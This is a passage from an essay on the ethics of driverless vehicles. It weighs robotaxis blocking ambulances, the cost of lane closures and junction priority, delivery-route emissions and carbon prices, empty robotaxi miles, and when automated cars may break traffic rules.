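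Many blockages only delay people, but they become dangerous if an ambulance is stuck behind them. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who sat behind two motionless Waymos at a traffic light for 50 minutes in May 2026 before the police resolved the problem. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* reports that Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, distinguishes long stops in a lane, which are odd and annoying, from more serious behaviour.

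On 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire on a street of bars in Austin. About eight minutes after the first 911 call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, according to The Austin Chronicle. The car was on its way to collect a passenger and blocked the street for about a minute (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a video of it). The ambulance took another route, and a police officer drove the car away, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). City officials said the blockage did not affect patient care, and The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) also found no significant effect on the response.

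Minutes later, four or five Waymos backed up at another junction with ambulances behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave them on as the light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote staff. The officials' reassurance was about the first blockage, so it does not show whether this longer one did any harm.

Harm from a short delay is hard to establish. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* examined the death of a badly injured crash victim in San Francisco, which some people linked to cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. Two emergency doctors thought a one-minute delay was unlikely to have made a difference. A 40-minute delay would be much more worrying.

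The Waymo on Nueces Street had no passengers. As far as the reports show, most of these blockages happened because the software was confused or waiting for an answer, and stopping did not benefit any passenger. Staff who respond faster and software that understands a police officer's hand signals would help other road users without making passengers less safe. Passenger safety conflicts with keeping traffic moving only when moving the car would endanger someone inside it.

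Counts of these incidents don't reliably show how often they happen. Austin had logged 248 reports about autonomous vehicles since 2023, but they range from collisions to stalled cars, and the city does not verify them. A CNN investigation, which Maxwell summarises, found hundreds of incidents in government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. These included cars that entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians and interfered with emergency crews. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and that it had cut its own emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

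Waymo's crash record is much better than that list suggests. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer crashes. Crashes with any injury were down 82%. The smallest reduction, 48%, was in rear-end crashes, which a stop in a traffic lane makes more likely.

The figures also leave out crashes that involved no contact with the Waymo. They would not include a crash in which a driver swerved around a stalled robotaxi and hit a cyclist, or the death of a patient in an ambulance stuck behind one. These gaps are probably too small to cancel out a 95% reduction, but a company with a good crash record could still clear its cars off the road faster.

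### How regulators responded

In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. The agency said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and that it would schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter named no company or incident, but Shepardson's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says* (2026) reported that it came weeks after a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route fire engines were taking to a burning apartment building. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that a week after the letter, the agency had still not opened a safety investigation into the problem and that it was unclear how it would punish a company. Waymo declined to comment.

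Texas has gone further, with new state regulations that require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Austin depends on the state because Texas cities cannot make their own rules for autonomous vehicles. The underlying law, passed in 2025 before the Austin shooting, lets the state's Department of Motor Vehicles investigate companies and suspend or revoke their permission to operate, which is a much bigger threat than a traffic fine.

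Austin's experience suggests what an emergency plan should cover. The city expects companies to use a digital boundary, called a geofence, to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency. On the night of the shooting, Waymo's geofence was slow to appear and much smaller.

California will penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). A member of San Francisco's governing board has also proposed local fines (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). A 30-minute threshold would cover the ambulance delay during the power cut, but neither of the Austin blockages if they lasted only minutes. It is also far too long for the sickest patients, because someone in cardiac arrest loses nearly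 90% of their chance of survival in half an hour at the Taipei rate of 7% a minute.

A fine for every blocked lane would give an operator a reason to keep driving when a passenger needs the car to stop. A time limit of about five minutes, with an exception while rescuers are treating a passenger inside the car, would avoid this problem and still push companies to clear the road quickly.

### What a blocked lane costs

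Suppose a robotaxi closes a lane for ten minutes, and 20 people arrive behind it each minute. The first waits ten minutes and the last hardly at all, so the 200 people wait five minutes each on average, or 1,000 minutes in total.

The official US values from earlier, $13.30 for an hour of travel time and $9.4 million for preventing a death, apply here too. The second figure, called the value of a statistical life, is not the price of any particular person. It reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $94 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $9.4 million to prevent one death. With these values,

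cost of the delay = (1,000 / 60) × $13.30 ≈ $222

break-even reduction in risk = $222 / $9,400,000 ≈ 2.4 per 100,000

By this calculation, the stop is worthwhile if it lowers the passenger's risk of death by more than about 1 in 42,000. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two values, so inflation that raises both by the same proportion does not change it.

By the earlier estimates, treatment a minute sooner saves 14 lives per 100,000 patients with confirmed heart attacks, well above the break-even. If only one in 20 reports of chest pain is a heart attack, it saves 0.7 lives per 100,000 reports, well below the break-even. Both estimates apply only if the stop brings treatment forward by a minute, which it usually does not if everyone is waiting for the same ambulance.

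The result depends heavily on how long the lane stays closed:

| Closure | People delayed | Average delay | Cost of delay | Break-even reduction in risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 40 | 1 minute | $9 | 0.09 per 100,000 |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes | $222 | 2.4 per 100,000 |
| 50 minutes | 1,000 | 25 minutes | $5,542 | 59 per 100,000 |

A closure five times as long causes 25 times as much total delay, because it holds up more people and for longer. In reality, some drivers would find another route, while the queue would take time to clear after the lane reopened. Still, halving a ten-minute closure removes about three-quarters of the delay. A robotaxi that stops in the lane so that a passer-by can help should therefore move as soon as it safely can. Unlike an ordinary car, it can drive itself away once the ambulance crew has taken the passenger out.

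### What the sum leaves out

One of the 200 people in the queue may also be having an emergency. If she has a confirmed heart attack, a five-minute delay raises her risk of death by about 70 per 100,000, nearly 30 times the value of everyone's lost time combined. The car cannot detect such a person, but if one in 10,000 people on the road is having a heart attack, the chance that the queue contains one is about 2%. This raises the break-even by 1.4 per 100,000, to 3.8. Delaying an ambulance on its way to a cardiac arrest would matter far more, because five minutes would remove between 30% and 63% of the patient's remaining chance of survival, depending on the estimate.

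An average value of time also hides large differences among the people who are not ill. A five-minute delay may not matter to a retired driver, but a cleaner with a strict employer may lose an hour's pay. A bus carrying 40 people counts as 40 in the sum, but a planner that counts vehicles would count it as one.

The hardest objection to answer is that the delays should not be added up at all. At the break-even point, an operator could make 42,400 such stops to save one life, delaying about 8.5 million people by five minutes each, or 81 years in total. Adding them up equates those 81 years with a death, though each person loses only five minutes.

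In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a technician trapped under equipment in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match to a huge audience. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should help him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint comparable to his. By the same reasoning, if a passenger's heart has stopped, the length of the traffic queue should not matter unless somebody in it is also in grave danger.

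The reasoning is weaker when the passenger faces only a tiny risk, and the sum is then a fair guide. People accept tiny risks to save time whenever they drive instead of staying at home. A car that stopped in the road for every slightly fast pulse would make travel impractical, including for its own passengers.

An operator can draw a workable line between the two cases, although there is no clear one and supporters of adding up small risks will point out that enough of them produce a death. If a dispatcher believes the passenger's life is in immediate danger, the car should stop wherever the passenger will get help soonest, and the operator should disregard ordinary delays to traffic. Otherwise, the car should stop somewhere out of traffic.

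### Who gets priority at junctions

Letting a sick passenger keep moving can also delay other road users. Suppose a city turns a light green early for a robotaxi, and 20 people on the cross street each wait 30 seconds longer. Those ten minutes of total delay are justified if they lower the passenger's risk of death by at least 0.024 per 100,000. Saving him a minute lowers it by about 30 times that, even if his chest pain has only a one in 20 chance of being a heart attack. Priority causes little delay when few cars have it, but if many do, they mostly delay each other.

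Some researchers imagine junctions without traffic lights, where a computer gives each automated car a reserved path and time to cross. The simplest version serves cars in the order they request a slot. *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) examines a version by Vasirani and Ossowski in which cars bid money for their slots. In simulations, drivers who paid more had shorter delays, but at a single junction the average delay was longer than under first come, first served.

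Across a network of junctions, the auction did better. Each junction set a minimum price and adjusted it to demand:

new price = old price × (1 + excess demand / capacity)

If 25 cars want to use a junction that can take 20, the price of using it rises by 25%. In a simulation based on Madrid's main roads, higher prices sent drivers to quieter routes, and average travel times were shorter than under first come, first served. But the price has no upper limit. If demand stayed 25% above capacity for ten rounds, as it might during an evacuation, when people most need to get through, the price would rise to more than nine times its starting level.

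The auction's assumption that the highest bidder values the slot the most fails when bidders have different incomes. If people bid according to their wages, someone who earns $200 an hour will pay $3.33 to save one minute, and someone who earns $15 an hour will pay $2.50 to save ten minutes. The richer driver wins, though the poorer one would have saved ten times as much time. The auction also excludes unconscious passengers, because they cannot bid.

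Santos and colleagues conclude that the scheme would conflict with Spanish law, which treats roads as public property that everyone may use equally. They recommend a maximum price and a way to cross for free, with the system telling drivers how long they would have to wait. Both changes would help, but a richer driver could still outbid a poorer one without exceeding the maximum. Emergencies would need to be exempt from the bidding.

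Even a free slot would not be enough if the sick passenger's car were tenth in the queue. Vasirani and Ossowski found that unlimited money could not reduce a driver's delay to zero, because slower cars were in front. To help an emergency trip, a junction therefore has to let the cars ahead through as well.

In *Engineering Social Justice into Traffic Control for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2016), Miloš Mladenović and Tristram McPherson propose letting users choose a priority level for each trip according to its urgency, using a system of non-monetary credits. They aim to make traffic control efficient while giving people equal access to it. Someone late for a job interview could use credits to get there faster and then accept lower priority on a trip to the shops.

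Credits would keep wealth out of the decision only if people could not sell them. Giving everyone the same number could also be unfair, because a person with two jobs on opposite sides of the city would run out sooner than someone who works at home. Credits suit events like job interviews better than medical emergencies, because people cannot plan how many emergencies they will have. A patient with a chronic illness should not lose priority because she already used it twice that month.

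Medical priority should therefore cost nothing, in money or credits, and should require a dispatcher's confirmation. Ambulances and fire engines on a call would go first, then any other vehicle carrying a confirmed emergency. If two such vehicles met at a junction, the one whose patient dispatchers had assessed as more seriously ill would go first, or the first to arrive if the patients were equally ill. Operators could not sell this priority as part of a premium service. Human-driven cars should qualify as well as robotaxis, because a mother driving her sick child to hospital in an old car has the same claim to a green light as a Waymo passenger. A city could give her one by letting dispatchers track her phone, with her permission, and change the lights as she approaches.

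## Environmental goals against delivery speed

A parcel that arrives six minutes late usually harms nobody, so delivery vans have no claim to priority at junctions. The software that runs an automated delivery fleet still has to weigh delivery time against energy use, carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, noise and driving through residential streets. Each decision is small, but the software repeats it on every trip.

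### The pollution-routing problem

Delivery companies use software to decide which van visits which customers and in what order. In the classical version of this task, the software looks for the shortest routes. *The Pollution-Routing Problem* (Bektaş and Laporte, 2011) adds fuel, emissions and drivers' time to the total cost. In this version, the software also chooses a speed for each stretch of road, and the vans must reach customers within agreed time slots.

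Koç, Bektaş and colleagues (2014), in *The Fleet Size and Mix Pollution-Routing Problem*, give the fuel formula. On a flat road at a steady speed, it has the form

fuel = *a* × distance / speed + *b* × weight × distance + *c* × distance × speed²

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are constants for the vehicle. The first term is large at low speeds, because the engine burns fuel for as long as it runs. The second is for moving the vehicle and its load, and the third is for air resistance. With the paper's figures for a small truck carrying one tonne, a 10 km drive works out as follows:

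| Speed | Time | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 60 minutes | 4.0 litres |
| 33 km/h | 18 minutes | 2.3 litres |
| 47 km/h | 13 minutes | 2.5 litres |
| 80 km/h | 7.5 minutes | 4.1 litres |

This truck uses the least fuel at 33 km/h, but at the paper's assumed driver wage of £7.92 an hour, the cheapest speed is 47 km/h. Automation removes the wage, which gives the company a reason to drive more slowly. However, a slower truck makes fewer deliveries a day, so each delivery has to cover more of the truck's fixed cost of £41.68 a day. Spreading that cost over eight hours puts the cheapest speed without a driver at about 43 km/h, rather than 33 km/h.

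Each extra tonne of load adds about 0.17 litres of fuel over the 10 km, so delivering the heaviest goods first can save fuel even if it makes the route longer. This is one reason the shortest, fastest and cleanest plans can differ. They differed when Koç and colleagues planned the same deliveries in several ways, using a test problem with 100 locations and real distances between British cities. The hours below are the drivers' pay divided by the hourly wage.

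| Plan | Distance | CO2 | Drivers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2,037 km | 382 kg | 44.0 hours |
| Fastest | 2,217 km | 388 kg | 43.0 hours |
| Cleanest | 2,241 km | 350 kg | 49.4 hours |

The cleanest plan emitted 10% less CO2 than the fastest one but took 15% more of the drivers' time. It also cost slightly less overall (£1,097 against £1,106) because it used a cheaper mix of vehicles.

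*The Role of Operational Research in Green Freight Transportation* (Bektaş, Ehmke and colleagues, 2018) calls a plan "win-win" if it has both the lowest cost and the lowest emissions. Such a plan always exists if fuel is the only cost, and a driverless fleet is closer to that condition because it pays no driver wages.

Slower driving does not always reduce emissions, however. *A matheuristic approach for the Pollution-Routing Problem* (2014) points out that plans with lower speeds can end up longer, and sometimes more polluting. *The Time-Dependent Pollution-Routing Problem* (Franceschetti, Honhon and colleagues, 2013) identifies cases where a van should finish a delivery and then wait for congestion to clear, which may save fuel. Waiting is cheaper without a driver, though the van still needs somewhere to park.

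### What recent studies found

Traffic can determine whether delivery speed and lower emissions conflict. In *Routing Around the Queue*, Maglaras, Boustras and colleagues (2026) simulated petrol cars choosing between a direct route with two sets of traffic lights and a slightly longer bypass with none. Without delays, the direct route takes about 161 seconds and the bypass 211. In light traffic, cars on the bypass emitted 433 grams of CO2, compared with 475 on the direct route. In heavy traffic, the direct route took 339 seconds, so the bypass was probably faster, and its emissions were 20.5% lower.

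A roadside unit then advised the cars, giving CO2 four times the weight of time. Total emissions fell by 3.28% in heavy traffic and did not clearly change in light traffic. But some of the advice was bad. Of the 63 cars originally bound for the bypass, 29 changed route, and emissions for that group rose by 10.4%.

They also found a flaw in the original scoring, which measured CO2 per second. A car waiting at a red light emits little each second, so a congested road scored as clean. They switched to CO2 per metre, which fixes that problem, but a planner comparing routes of different lengths still needs the total for the trip.

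Electric fleets face similar choices because their energy use also depends on speed, weight and hills. *Coupled Routing and Charge Schedule Optimization of Electrified Delivery Truck Fleets* (2026) models these effects. For delivery drones, *Energy-Efficient Drone Logistics for Last-Mile Delivery* (2026) found that planning for energy instead of distance saved energy in 67% of test cases. The plan that used less energy was sometimes a longer route or a separate flight for each customer. In mixed fleets, the choice of vehicle can matter more than the route. *Eco-Conscious Customers Behavior in Capacitated Two-Echelon Location-Routing Models for Sustainable Last-Mile Delivery* (2025) found that minimising distance instead of emissions saved few kilometres but could raise emissions substantially.

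How often the vans go out may affect emissions most. *Evaluation of Emissions Reduction in Urban Pickup Systems* (Pitera, Sandoval and Goodchild, 2023) examined the University of Washington's mail service. Better routes could cut emissions by almost 6% on average and costs by 9%. Reducing deliveries to once a day could cut emissions by close to 35%, but costs by only about 3%. A company that considers only costs would have little reason to make that change, especially if customers like frequent deliveries.

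### The price at which the choice flips

Suppose a driverless diesel van can reach a customer by two routes:

| Route | Time | CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 30 minutes | 6 kg |
| Slower road | 36 minutes | 5 kg |

Suppose also that each extra minute costs 15 pence: 10 for the use of the van and 5 for the customer's wait. The slower road then costs 90 pence in time. It also saves fuel. At £1.40 and 2.32 kg of CO2 per litre, the figures Koç and colleagues use, emitting 1 kg less saves about 60 pence. The choice flips at

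carbon price = (cost of extra time − fuel saved) / CO2 saved = (£0.90 − £0.60) / 0.001 tonnes = £300 per tonne

The van should take the slower road if emissions are priced above £300 a tonne, and the main road if the price is lower. A human driver paid £15 an hour would add £1.50 to the cost of the slower road and raise the threshold to £1,800 a tonne.

Governments publish carbon values for use in their own decisions. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) explains that the British figure is the cost of cutting emissions enough to meet legal targets. The American and German figures are social costs of carbon, which are estimates of the damage a tonne of CO2 does. Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in 2023. *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026), from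 Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, gives the German estimates.

| Official value | Central figure per tonne | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, for 2025 | £273 | £137 to £410 |
| United States, for 2025 | $210 | $130 to $360 |
| Germany, for 2026 | None | €350 or €1,000 |

The driverless van would take the main road at the central British or American value, and the slower road at the top of the British range or the higher German value. The central British result is very close. The value is in 2022 prices, and 10% inflation since then would reverse the choice. The van with a human driver would take the main road at every value in the table.

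The two German figures differ because of a moral choice about how much weight to give the welfare of future generations. The €1,000 figure gives it the same weight as the welfare of people alive now, and the €350 figure gives it less, according to Umweltbundesamt's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. The agency adds that the model leaves out many kinds of damage, including most from extreme weather and lost biodiversity, and that including them would probably raise the estimates at least tenfold. The human-driven van should also take the slower road if even the lower figure is multiplied by ten.

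Franceschetti and colleagues left a carbon price out of their calculations because they considered the methods for estimating it "rather subjective". That description is fair, but omitting the price has the same effect as setting it at zero. The US government has also moved towards omitting it. A May 2025 White House memo, quoted by Friedman, ended the policy of keeping "a uniform estimate" of the cost of greenhouse gases.

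In the simulation by Maglaras and colleagues, taking the bypass in light traffic saves 42 grams of CO2 and adds up to 50 seconds of delay. With time valued at $13.30 an hour, as before, a 50-second delay costs about $4,400 per tonne of CO2 saved, before counting the fuel saved. Few people would accept that price if they saw it, and there are cheaper ways to cut emissions. However, the delay was probably shorter than 50 seconds, because that figure leaves out waiting at red lights.

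For electric vans, the carbon argument for slower routes weakens as the power supply gets cleaner. Britain's official figure for emissions per unit of electricity fell by about 26% in 2026, according to Circular Ecology's *DESNZ Release 2026 UK GHG Conversion Factors* (2026). If a slower route's cost and electricity savings stay the same, the flip price (the carbon price at which that route becomes the better choice) rises by about 35%. Part of the official drop reflects a change of method, so the real change in a van's emissions is smaller.

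### Using a limit instead of a price

A company can avoid naming a carbon price by giving the software a limit. With the same two routes, the result depends on where the limit is:

| Instruction | Route |
|---|---|
| Emit as little as possible, but arrive within 32 minutes | Main road |
| Emit as little as possible, but arrive within 40 minutes | Slower road |
| Arrive as soon as possible, but emit no more than 5.5 kg | Slower road |
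| Arrive as soon as possible, but emit no more than 7 kg | Main road |

Putting a price on emissions means treating every kilogram as equally important and accepting any emission if it saves enough time. With a delivery deadline, arriving early has no value and arriving even a minute late is unacceptable. A deadline suits a hospital that needs a blood sample before the laboratory closes, but not most parcels.

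A cap on each trip suits CO2 poorly because the climate responds to total emissions, and no particular harm begins when one van passes 5.5 kg. A cap would also exclude any customer who lives so far away that every route exceeds it. Limiting the fleet's total emissions works better. If 100 vans face the choice above and the company allows 550 kg in total, at least 50 must take the slower road, and the software can pick the ones whose delay matters least.

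A fleet cap still implies a carbon price. This is the price per tonne at which the slower road becomes worthwhile for the last van that has to take it to meet the cap. If the price is £2,000, the company may decide the cap is too tight, whereas a price of £20 means the cap has little effect.

The company can also compare the options before choosing between them. *The bi-objective Pollution-Routing Problem* (Demir, Bektaş and Laporte) treats fuel and driving time as separate, conflicting goals, so a planner can see how much fuel each extra hour of driving would save. This is practical for planning a fleet's daily schedule, but not for deciding where a van should turn in traffic.

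### Who sets the rate and who pays for speed

Bektaş, Ehmke and colleagues describe the weights on cost and emissions as "user-defined". The user is normally the delivery company, which pays for the fuel and the vans but not for most of the damage from emissions and noise. A company that chose the weights alone would therefore have a reason to set the weight on emissions too low.

A common minimum would prevent that. The Regulatory Policy Committee wants government departments to share one carbon value so that they don't implicitly value emissions differently, and the same argument applies to delivery companies. If one company spends £1,800 to save a tonne of CO2 while another refuses to spend £100, the same money could have saved 18 times as much at the second company. Companies could still exceed the official value if they told customers about any delays. Who has the authority to set the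 minimum is a wider question about public priorities.

Customers who choose fast delivery should normally pay for the emissions it adds. In the example, taking the main road adds 1 kg of CO2, which is worth 27 pence at the British carbon value. An express order that needs its own trip adds all 6 kg, or £1.64. These charges are too small to change many people's choices, and they do not remove any CO2 unless the company spends the money on cutting emissions. Making slow delivery the default would probably achieve more, because many people do not mind waiting. A housebound person who has run out of something essential should not pay extra for fast delivery.

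Urgency changes the cost of delay, and so the flip price:

| Delivery | Assumed cost of a 6-minute delay | Flip price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel left on the doorstep | £0.60 | £0 |
| Parcel for a customer waiting at home | £0.90 | £300 |
| Medicine that a patient needs now | £30 | £29,400 |

The van should therefore take the slower road when it carries the doorstep parcel, even if carbon has no price, and the main road when it carries the urgent medicine, at any plausible carbon price. But not all medicine is urgent, and a repeat prescription for next week can wait as long as a book. A pharmacist could give the latest time at which the medicine would still be useful, and the van could take the cleanest route that meets it. Carbon is irrelevant for the man with chest pain in the standard case, because by the earlier estimates a minute saved is worth about $1,300 if his heart attack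 is confirmed, while a kilogram of CO2 is worth about 21 cents.

### Quiet streets and protected areas

A route can have the lowest total cost and still be unfair to the people who live along it. Suppose 200 vans take a shortcut through a residential street every night, and each saves 0.1 kg of CO2 per trip. Together they save 20 kg a night, worth £5.46 at the British value of carbon. If 40 households live on the street, the saving is about 14 pence per household per night, while each household has 200 vans passing its home.

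A planner can add a cost for noise. The German handbook includes one, but its figures are national averages, and the German Environment Agency's *Climate action pays off* recommends local data where they exist. An average is a poor guide to the effect of noise on a street where people sleep with their windows open. Even with an accurate figure, total noise could keep growing if the cost per van were small enough. A limit on the number of vans per street each night would protect residents better.

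Residents can't reasonably demand that no vans come, since they order parcels too. The vans they keep out also have to use other roads. People live on main roads too, often in cheaper homes, and they already hear most of the traffic. If the alternative is to send all 200 vans past those homes, spreading the vans over several streets may be fairer, even though it disturbs more people.

Protected areas need a different approach, because wildlife cannot relocate or accept compensation. Yu and colleagues mention vehicles that reroute to avoid ecologically sensitive zones, which may mean driving further and emitting more. The detour would then be a loss if only carbon were counted. If vans would crush toads migrating to a breeding pond, closing the road to deliveries for those weeks makes more sense than putting a price on each toad. The closure could still exempt urgent medicine.

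### More trips and empty vehicles

Cleaner routes may not lower total emissions, because cheaper and more convenient transport can increase travel. The bypass saved about 9% per trip in light traffic, but 10% more trips would cancel that saving. Yu and colleagues warn that agentic vehicles could increase total driving and urban sprawl if nobody regulates them.

Robotaxis provide the best evidence on empty driving. In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim analysed Waymo's reports to California's regulator on 86 million miles of driving from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars carried a passenger for only about 54% of those miles. Empty driving per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8 as the service grew, but the share of miles driven empty has stayed at 43–45% since mid-2025.

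How much empty driving matters depends on what the robotaxi replaces. Human-driven ride-hailing cars also run empty for an estimated 40% or more of their miles, so replacing them with robotaxis changes little. If a robotaxi replaces a private car that would have driven straight to the destination, total mileage rises by nearly 80%. An electric robotaxi might still emit less than a petrol car, but it would take up more road space. Streetsblog California's *why robot driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers as normal* (2026) argues that a company that controls a whole fleet should be able to program its routes to avoid excessive empty driving. So far, robotaxi companies have not reduced the share of empty miles much below that of human drivers.

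Delivery fleets can reduce empty running by collecting goods on the way back, which Bektaş, Ehmke and colleagues describe as an effective way to control emissions. Promises of very fast delivery make this harder, because a van that has to leave at once can't wait for a full load or a return load. Small vehicles also do more environmental damage for the amount they carry. By the German agency's figures, a diesel truck under 7.5 tonnes does about four times as much damage per tonne-kilometre as a large articulated one (Umweltbundesamt, 2026).

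Growth in travel demand can outweigh the emissions saved by better routing across a city. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) modelled commuting in six US cities. Routing drivers to limit carbon emissions reduced total emissions, but in most of the cities emissions still grew faster than the population. Widening 0.46% of the road links cut emissions by 3% and travel time by 28%. However, the model ties the number of trips to population, so it leaves out any extra trips that faster roads would attract. A 28% cut in travel time could easily attract enough trips to cancel the 3% saving in emissions.

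Some people would reply that governments should handle this trade-off through prices and regulation, and that a van should take the cheapest lawful route. They have a good point about the number of trips, which no vehicle can control by choosing its route. A carbon price also applies equally to every vehicle, so a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one.

But the reply assumes that governments have set adequate prices and rules. Germany charges €55–65 per tonne for CO2 from transport fuel in 2026 (Energy Market Price, 2026), less than a fifth of its own agency's lower damage estimate. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it was eliminating all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (EPA, 2026). In either country, a van that followed market prices alone would not account for most of the damage its emissions cause.

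Until that changes, a company can add the missing part of the carbon price to its own calculations. In Germany, that would be at least €285 per tonne, the gap between the €65 it may already pay in the price of fuel and the lower official estimate. Germany's fuel scheme does not cap the number of allowances, so any emissions the company avoids lower the total. Under a strict cap, somebody else could use the allowance that one van did not need.

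A carbon charge adds little to the cost of running an electric robotaxi, however far it drives without passengers, so empty driving needs a separate charge. Yu and colleagues suggest linking a vehicle's environmental performance to its charges or to where it may drive. A city could charge for each empty mile, with a lower rate for vehicles on their way to a pickup. Without the lower rate, passengers would wait longer in places where few cars are nearby.

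## Why the priorities need reasons, and who should set them

A city that charges robotaxis for empty miles is putting quieter roads ahead of shorter waits for a ride. Every limit, ranking and weight in a vehicle's software involves this kind of choice. In the red-light example, the car stayed at the line when breaking the rule carried a penalty of 2, and crossed when the penalty was removed. An engineer can calculate the effect of each setting but needs some other reason to prefer one.

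### What data cannot settle

Himmelreich (2020) gives the example of left turns across oncoming traffic in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*. Each turn carries a negligible risk, but a large fleet makes so many turns that some will injure people. Sending the cars round the block instead would prevent those injuries but make trips longer.

Suppose the detour takes an extra minute and prevents one injury in every 2 million turns. Passengers then give up 2 million minutes, or 3.8 years, for each injury prevented. More crash data would make that figure more accurate, but it would not show whether preventing an injury is worth 3.8 years of other people's time.

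The official values for time and for preventing a death can be used to calculate an answer, but doing so assumes that willingness to pay is the right measure and that it doesn't matter if passengers save the time while a cyclist suffers the injury.

Moral theory might supply the missing priority. Himmelreich suggests that a utilitarian would probably favour the left turns if quick trips create more happiness than detours. But it is an open question whether any one theory is correct, and he thinks that even the best-supported theory should not simply be programmed into the car, because people should have some freedom to act on their own judgement. Engineers can't just copy what people do now either. How readily drivers yield at crossings may depend on a pedestrian's age, race or gender, and nobody should program a car to do the same. Even if everyone's preferences were fair, people could still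 disagree, and a survey would only measure that disagreement.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave another reason why rules need judgement behind them. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but its makers may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. They wanted a peaceful park but had not decided how much peace to give up for children's enjoyment, so somebody has to decide that when the question comes up.

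Lawmakers wrote the rules on red lights for human drivers, who can explain themselves to a police officer or a judge. They had no reason to decide what a driverless car should do when its passenger may be dying. A more detailed rule would settle that case but miss another. Hart's argument is about such exceptions. He also thought that general rules work well in most cases, and a red light is clear on nearly every trip.

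### The case for leaving it to existing law

Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, and collaborators at Ford argue that society has already done most of this weighing. Their project grew out of Ford's policy of always following the law, according to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*. They asked whether that policy applied to automated driving and whether a car could ever ethically break a traffic law.

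Their answer, from D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, is that driving already has a social contract. It consists of the traffic code, court decisions, defences such as necessity, and the duty of care that each road user owes the others. They turn this into three ranked obligations: the car must maintain its duty of care to everyone, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code. It may set aside a traffic rule only if

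- a collision is imminent,
- the car cannot avoid it lawfully,
- following the rule would cause greater harm, and
- breaking the rule would not breach the car's duty to anyone else.

The car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a pedestrian who steps out in front of it, provided the other lane is empty. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car must brake in its own lane, even if it will still hit the pedestrian. Where the law uses vague words such as "practicable", the car may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, such as passing a double-parked van, as long as the risk is reasonable.

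Gerdes (2023) makes the same argument about safety in general in *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*. He thinks society answered the question of how safe is safe enough when it required human drivers to act reasonably, keep a lookout and control their vehicles. Julian De Freitas and colleagues take a related view in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021), proposing to test cars for the common sense of a reasonable driver instead of asking whom a car should sacrifice.

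This approach has advantages. Legislators and judges have refined the law over a century, the public can read it, and engineers do not have to calculate what one person's life is worth compared with another's. It works well when a pedestrian steps into the road.

It works less well for the man in the standard case. His danger comes from a blocked artery, and no collision is imminent, so the principles require the car to wait at the red light. Yet D'Amato and colleagues support their account of necessity with *People v. Morris* (1987), a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". They also quote Florida's jury instructions, which do not limit the defence to collisions. Henry Prakken, who studies law and artificial intelligence, also thought that traffic law and ethics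 almost completely coincide, but in a paper they discuss, he gave the example of case law that accepts running a red light to get an injured person to hospital.

So the law leaves more room for exceptions than the principles do. D'Amato and colleagues may have been wise to narrow it, since a car can detect an imminent collision much more reliably than a heart attack. But they chose to do so, and that choice puts predictable driving ahead of a sick passenger's chances. They also chose a strict reading of the duty of care, which they defend with the view that individual rights outrank the best total result. Many people accept this view, though utilitarians reject it.

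D'Amato and colleagues give reasons for their priorities, as Yu and colleagues ask, and in ordinary traffic the two approaches would produce cars that behave almost the same way. They differ over what a company should do when it believes a rule gives the wrong result. D'Amato and colleagues want it to obey the rule and take the matter to regulators, because this allows more public input than letting programmers choose which laws to follow. Someone who thinks a good justification is enough would let the company act on that justification before going to regulators.

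Existing guidance does not remove the need for judgement in everyday driving either. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) points out that benchmarks like the United Nations' test scenarios help with critical events, such as avoiding a crash, but do not cover all the ethically difficult situations in ordinary traffic.

### Strict compliance or limited exceptions

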